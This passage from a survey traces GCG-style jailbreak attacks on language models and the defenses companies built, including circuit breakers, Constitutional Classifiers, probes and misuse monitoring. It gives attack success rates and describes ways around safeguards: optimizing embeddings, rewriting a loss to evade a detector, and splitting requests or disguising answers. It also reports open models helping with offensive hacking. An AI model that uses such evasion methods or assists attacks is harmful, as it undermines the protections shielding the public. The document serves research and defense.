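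By late 2026, some researchers no longer include GCG when they test closed models. *DACE* (2026) omits it because these models do not expose gradients, and instead compares language-model attackers on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. An attacker trained against open models beat the base attacker in all eight combinations of method and target, although only five of the differences were individually statistically significant. Training on open models can thus still help against closed ones, in this case by building a general skill at writing attacks that transfers between models and may be more durable than any particular string.

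Researchers do not fully understand why strings transfer between models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proposes that it depends on where an attack operates. Different language models read the same text, so an attack on the text can work on several of them. But each model builds its own internal representation of what it reads, and an attack on that representation should transfer only if the two models' representations are closely aligned. This would explain why image jailbreaks have mostly failed to transfer between models that accept images. It does not explain why GCG's strings failed to transfer to GPT-5. The cause could be better safety training, added filters, or a greater difference between GPT-5 and the small models on which researchers develop the strings.

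Fredrikson has given a more alarming account of transfer. He was interviewed for *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a CyberScoop podcast episode of September 24, 2026, and the summary of the interview mentions jailbreaks from small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". The summary doesn't include model names, dates or success rates, and the description would fit the 2023 experiments, when GPT-4 was a frontier system.

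Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in people taking jailbreaks seriously. Its customers include the leading AI companies, and according to Kahn, its latest contest offers $300,000 in prizes from sponsors including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Fredrikson's remark that models have become more robust does not exaggerate the danger, though it flatters the company's customers. Without published rates, the podcast adds little to the evidence from Hofer and colleagues.

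### What gradient attacks are still good for

In 2023, Jain and colleagues raised a more basic objection to white-box attacks. They argued that anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it to comply with harmful requests, and so has little reason to search for a suffix. This seems right for someone who wants harmful answers from a model on their own computer.

The argument is less convincing when the target is somebody else's system. A company might use an open model such as GPT-OSS-Safeguard to screen messages, or build an email agent on Qwen. An attacker could download the same weights and search for a string that works on the company's copy, but retraining the download would not change that copy. Hofer and colleagues therefore treat white-box access as the normal assumption for agents built on open models. GCG needs the weights, which the attacker has in this case, so the attack does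 not have to transfer to a different model.

Gradient attacks also help developers measure how robust their own models are. Because developers have the weights, they can run attacks that outsiders cannot and see how a model performs in a bad case. *Claudini* proposes that any new defense should have to withstand attacks designed by AI agents before anyone believes claims about its robustness. The retraining objection matters little for this use, because the developer wants to find weaknesses in the current model.

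Carlini and colleagues found in 2023 that a failed attack may only show that the search was poor. A developer who tried only GCG on Llama 3 would have concluded that the model was robust, but random search would have shown that it was not. Nasr and colleagues therefore advise developers to treat survival of automated attacks as necessary but not sufficient, and to give human testers full details of the defenses. However, Boreiko and colleagues note that human testing has missed many successful automated attacks, often ones that look unnatural.

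## How AI companies patched the attack and which safeguards have held

People use the word "patch" for three different responses to a jailbreak, and each leaves an attacker something to try:

- A company can block known strings by rejecting any message that contains a published suffix. This costs almost nothing and rarely affects harmless messages, but an attacker can run GCG again and get a new string.
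- It can train the model to resist a whole class of attack. An attacker can then look for a class that the training left out, and anyone who has the new weights can search for a string that beats them.
- It can add checks around the model, such as a safeguard classifier, a separate model that reads messages or answers and blocks harmful ones. An attacker has to get past the checks as well as the model, but may find one input that fools both.

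### What the companies did in 2023

The GCG team gave the companies little time to do more than block specific strings. The team told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about the attack in the same week that it published the paper, Metz (2023) reported in The New York Times. It printed some working suffixes, held others back and released the code for making more. On the paper's website, Zou and colleagues predicted that some of the printed strings would "likely cease to function after some time".

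OpenAI told the Times that it was "consistently working" on making its models more robust, and Google said it would keep improving the guardrails already in Bard. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said, "There is more work to be done." He also told WIRED that Anthropic was "experimenting with ways to strengthen base model guardrails", according to TechRadar's *AI chatbots like ChatGPT could be security nightmares*. None of the companies described a specific change or claimed a fix in these statements. Fredrikson told Carnegie Mellon University that there was no "convincing way to stop this from happening".

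On December 9, 2023, Kolter presented Zou and colleagues' attack in a public talk and tried it live on ChatGPT. He used GPT-3.5 and warned that the attack worked only about half the time. It worked on the first attempt, and ChatGPT answered a question it normally refused, about stealing a car. The suffix closely resembled one the team had published in July, so OpenAI had not blocked every near-copy of the published strings.

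The demonstration is good evidence that the attack still worked, but Kolter was partly guessing about what the companies had done. He thought they had only blocked the exact string that appeared in press coverage, probably because so many people were pasting it in. He also said the attacks had stopped working on ChatGPT around October, when it would begin an answer and then withdraw it. He suspected OpenAI had added a moderation model and then removed it because it interfered with ordinary use, but he could not confirm this. Claude 1 had also become much harder to break, though the team could still do it with some manual work. He thought Anthropic had given it a protection developed for Claude 2. If he was right about ChatGPT and Claude, OpenAI and Anthropic had both tried more than blocking a string.

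Checks around the model could also be attacked. Meta released a safeguard classifier called Llama Guard in the week of the talk, and Kolter said his team ran GCG on it the same day. They found a string that made it label a question about bomb-making as safe, and the same string worked on other harmful content. Kolter acknowledged that Meta had not designed Llama Guard to withstand such attacks.

Kolter saw defense as partly an economic question. He thought it was probably not worth the cost for chatbots but necessary for agents that read untrusted material. Later work on safeguards has therefore had to make defenses cheaper as well as stronger.

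### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested a Mistral model that other researchers had trained on attacks generated by GCG, a defense that Jain and colleagues had not tried. GCG succeeded on 7.8% of requests, compared with 88.7% for an ordinary Mistral model, but the PAIR attack still succeeded on 59.9%. The model also did worse in conversation, though other differences in the two models' training may explain some of the gap.

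The paper's own method, circuit breakers, does not depend on examples of attacks. Kolter and Fredrikson are among the authors, and most of the team's work on it took place at Gray Swan or in an advisory role there. The method acts on a model's representations, the lists of numbers that it computes internally as it reads and writes. The team starts with two copies of a model, freezes one and trains the other. When the trained copy processes harmful text, its representations should become unrelated to those of the frozen copy. When it processes ordinary text, they should stay the same. The loss has a part for each goal:

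$$\mathcal{L} = c_h \max\bigl(0, \cos(r_h, r'_h)\bigr) + c_o \lVert r_o - r'_o \rVert_2$$

Here $r$ is a representation in the frozen copy and $r'$ is the matching one in the trained copy, for harmful text ($h$) or ordinary text ($o$). The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The maximum stops the training from pushing them apart past a right angle. The weight $c_h$ starts high and $c_o$ starts near zero, and they are equal by the end of training.

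If a jailbreak gets the model to begin a harmful answer, the answer breaks down because the representations needed to continue it are no longer there. A developer needs examples of harmful answers, but not of every input that might produce one. Llama 3 refused most harmful requests, so the team trained it on the harmful answers with the requests removed. This let them target the states that the model enters after a jailbreak has got past its refusal.

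The table gives attack success rates from the paper. The last row gives scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten. The embedding attack directly adjusts the numbers that represent the input tokens, so the result doesn't have to correspond to any real text.

| Attack | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with circuit breakers | Mistral | Mistral trained on GCG | Mistral with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
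| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Human-written | 8.3% | 0.0% | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% |
| Embedding | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% |
| MT-Bench score | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |

Circuit breakers protected against a wider range of attacks than training on GCG did, and barely reduced the models' conversational ability. The most surprising result was the low success rate of the embedding attack, because an attacker who can freely adjust the numbers that represent the prompt should nearly always succeed.

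A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) showed in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the original embedding attack had been too weak. Changing how the search adjusted the embeddings and where it started raised the attack's success rate to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama 3. When they also sampled 20 answers per request during the search, the attack succeeded on 100% of requests to both models. It also reached 100% on Llama 2, Vicuna and an ordinary Mistral model, so circuit breakers gave no measurable protection against it.

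This attack adjusts embeddings directly, so it requires access to the model's weights and can't be carried out through a chat window. Schwinn and Geisler call it unrealistically strong for testing closed models and consider it relevant mostly to open ones. But Nasr and colleagues later showed that text attacks can also beat circuit breakers.

### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's best-documented defense, which uses one classifier to check the user's message and another to check the model's answer. The team writes rules, called a constitution, about what to allow and what to block. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, allow high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes thousands of examples from these rules. The team varies them by translating them, paraphrasing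 them and adding known jailbreaks, then trains both classifiers on the results.

The output classifier re-evaluates the answer after every token and can stop it partway through. A GCG adversarial suffix may get the model to answer, but the harmful answer still has to get past the classifier. Sharma and colleagues list GCG among the attacks that the output classifier mitigates.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype meant to block answers to questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offering rewards of up to $15,000. It counts 183 of them as active. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, but the prototype also refused many harmless requests. The team then built a more practical version, which cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to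 4.4% (*Exstill*, 2026). This version increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human testing were on the prototype, not this version.

In a later summary, Anthropic says a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues report none, so the later count presumably includes another contest.

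*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Attackers had found they could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the question. These tricks often made the model less capable. On a difficult science test, one lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32.3%. Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question.

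Running that classifier on every conversation took a lot of computing power, so the team added a first check that needs less. In the final version, this check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model has already computed. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. In the table, a breach is a method that got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

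| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Breaches | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small, then large exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are large. *Exstill* reports Anthropic's estimate that computation rises by roughly 1%. A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million messages, some of them presumably justified. Jain and colleagues' perplexity filter would cause far more.

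The improvement in robustness is less certain. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 breaches on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The participants also attacked different Claude models, and Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty program, using automated tools and substantial effort, did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two exchange classifiers.

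### Why other detectors fell

Stand-alone detectors have a much worse record against adaptive attacks, both in Nasr and colleagues' study and since. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) attacked a detector that checks a model's representations for signs of a jailbreak. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for versions of GCG on Llama 3. Derya and Sunar rewrote GCG's loss to both jailbreak the model and evade the detector, and succeeded 46.2% of the time on average and 53.4% in the best case. In their own tests, their replacement detector held the strongest adaptive attack they could devise to 7%.

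Much of the difference between these results and Anthropic's comes from the attackers' access to the system. Derya and Sunar had the weights and knew exactly how the detector worked, so they could measure their search's progress at every step. Anthropic's participants had only black-box access. Their task was also harder, since they had to find one method that got detailed answers to many questions despite the model's own refusals and the classifiers. Because Anthropic's classifiers cover a few narrow subjects, they can also be strict without blocking much ordinary use.

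The studies also count success differently. Derya and Sunar report the share of requests on which a completed search succeeded, while Cunningham and colleagues divide the number of breaches by the total number of prompts tried. Five breaches in 569,000 attempts is a tiny rate, but an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it.

Stronger attackers have also beaten the deployed classifiers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes an automated attack that got 92% to 100% of its prompts past Anthropic's biology classifier on three Claude models and reduced the models' capabilities by less than 5%. The test used only 25 questions, but it is evidence that the classifiers are not secure against an expert with good tools.

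Anthropic has since automated its own testing. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal as completed in October, after a comparison on the biological-weapons classifiers. Anthropic was judging its own system, but the result suggests that automated attacks can now match large groups of people on at least this task.

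### Closed models in 2026

The most useful independent comparison comes from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that has also tested safeguards for OpenAI and Anthropic. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), it built a program that combined known jailbreak techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four closed models. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

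FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. For Grok, it cost $58 to find an attack that worked in every field tested, and $24 to find one for hacking alone. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its program would cost more than $14,000. It attributes the most robust safeguards to over a year of investment in layered defenses. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses a quick check on all traffic and a more expensive one where needed.

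The leaderboard measures resistance to a low-effort attacker. FAR.AI held back some of its attacks and found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. The result for Claude is therefore compatible with the automated attack on earlier Claude models. By July 2026 the best closed models could withstand low-effort combinations of known tricks, but other closed models could not, and attackers can choose which model to target.

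Companies also still patch individual attacks. In June 2026, a jailbreak of Anthropic's models led the US government to impose export controls on them. When the models returned in July, Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Blocking a technique is broader than blocking a single string, but the figure applies only to that technique.

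A closed model's developer can also respond after an attack succeeds, because it can see who is using the model and can update, restrict or withdraw it (Hadley, 2026, *Guardrails Under Test*). *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, developed with the help of GCG co-author Nicholas Carlini, in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse just after answering. On Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The system cannot take back an answer, and the comparison would not reveal misuse that both it and the classifier missed, but Anthropic says the system has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods did not. In November, Anthropic also began publicly testing a tool for finding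 misuse spread across many requests from business customers whose data it does not keep (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*).

### Open-weight models in 2026

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without any classifier or monitoring. The only remaining safeguard is the safety training inside the model, and the attack on circuit breakers shows that such training can do little against a person who controls the weights. The developer cannot recall or update downloaded copies.

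In some recent open models, this training did not stop even undisguised requests. The British and American government institutes for AI security tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights in July 2026 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder reports that the model helped with developing exploits and with offensive hacking "without pushback". The assessment covered only cyber tasks, at which Kimi K3 was much less capable than the leading American models.

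FAR.AI tested another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a wider range of dangers. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) call the results "stark" and the safeguards brittle across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. A company that offers an open model through its own website can add classifiers to that service, but they don't protect the copies that other people run.
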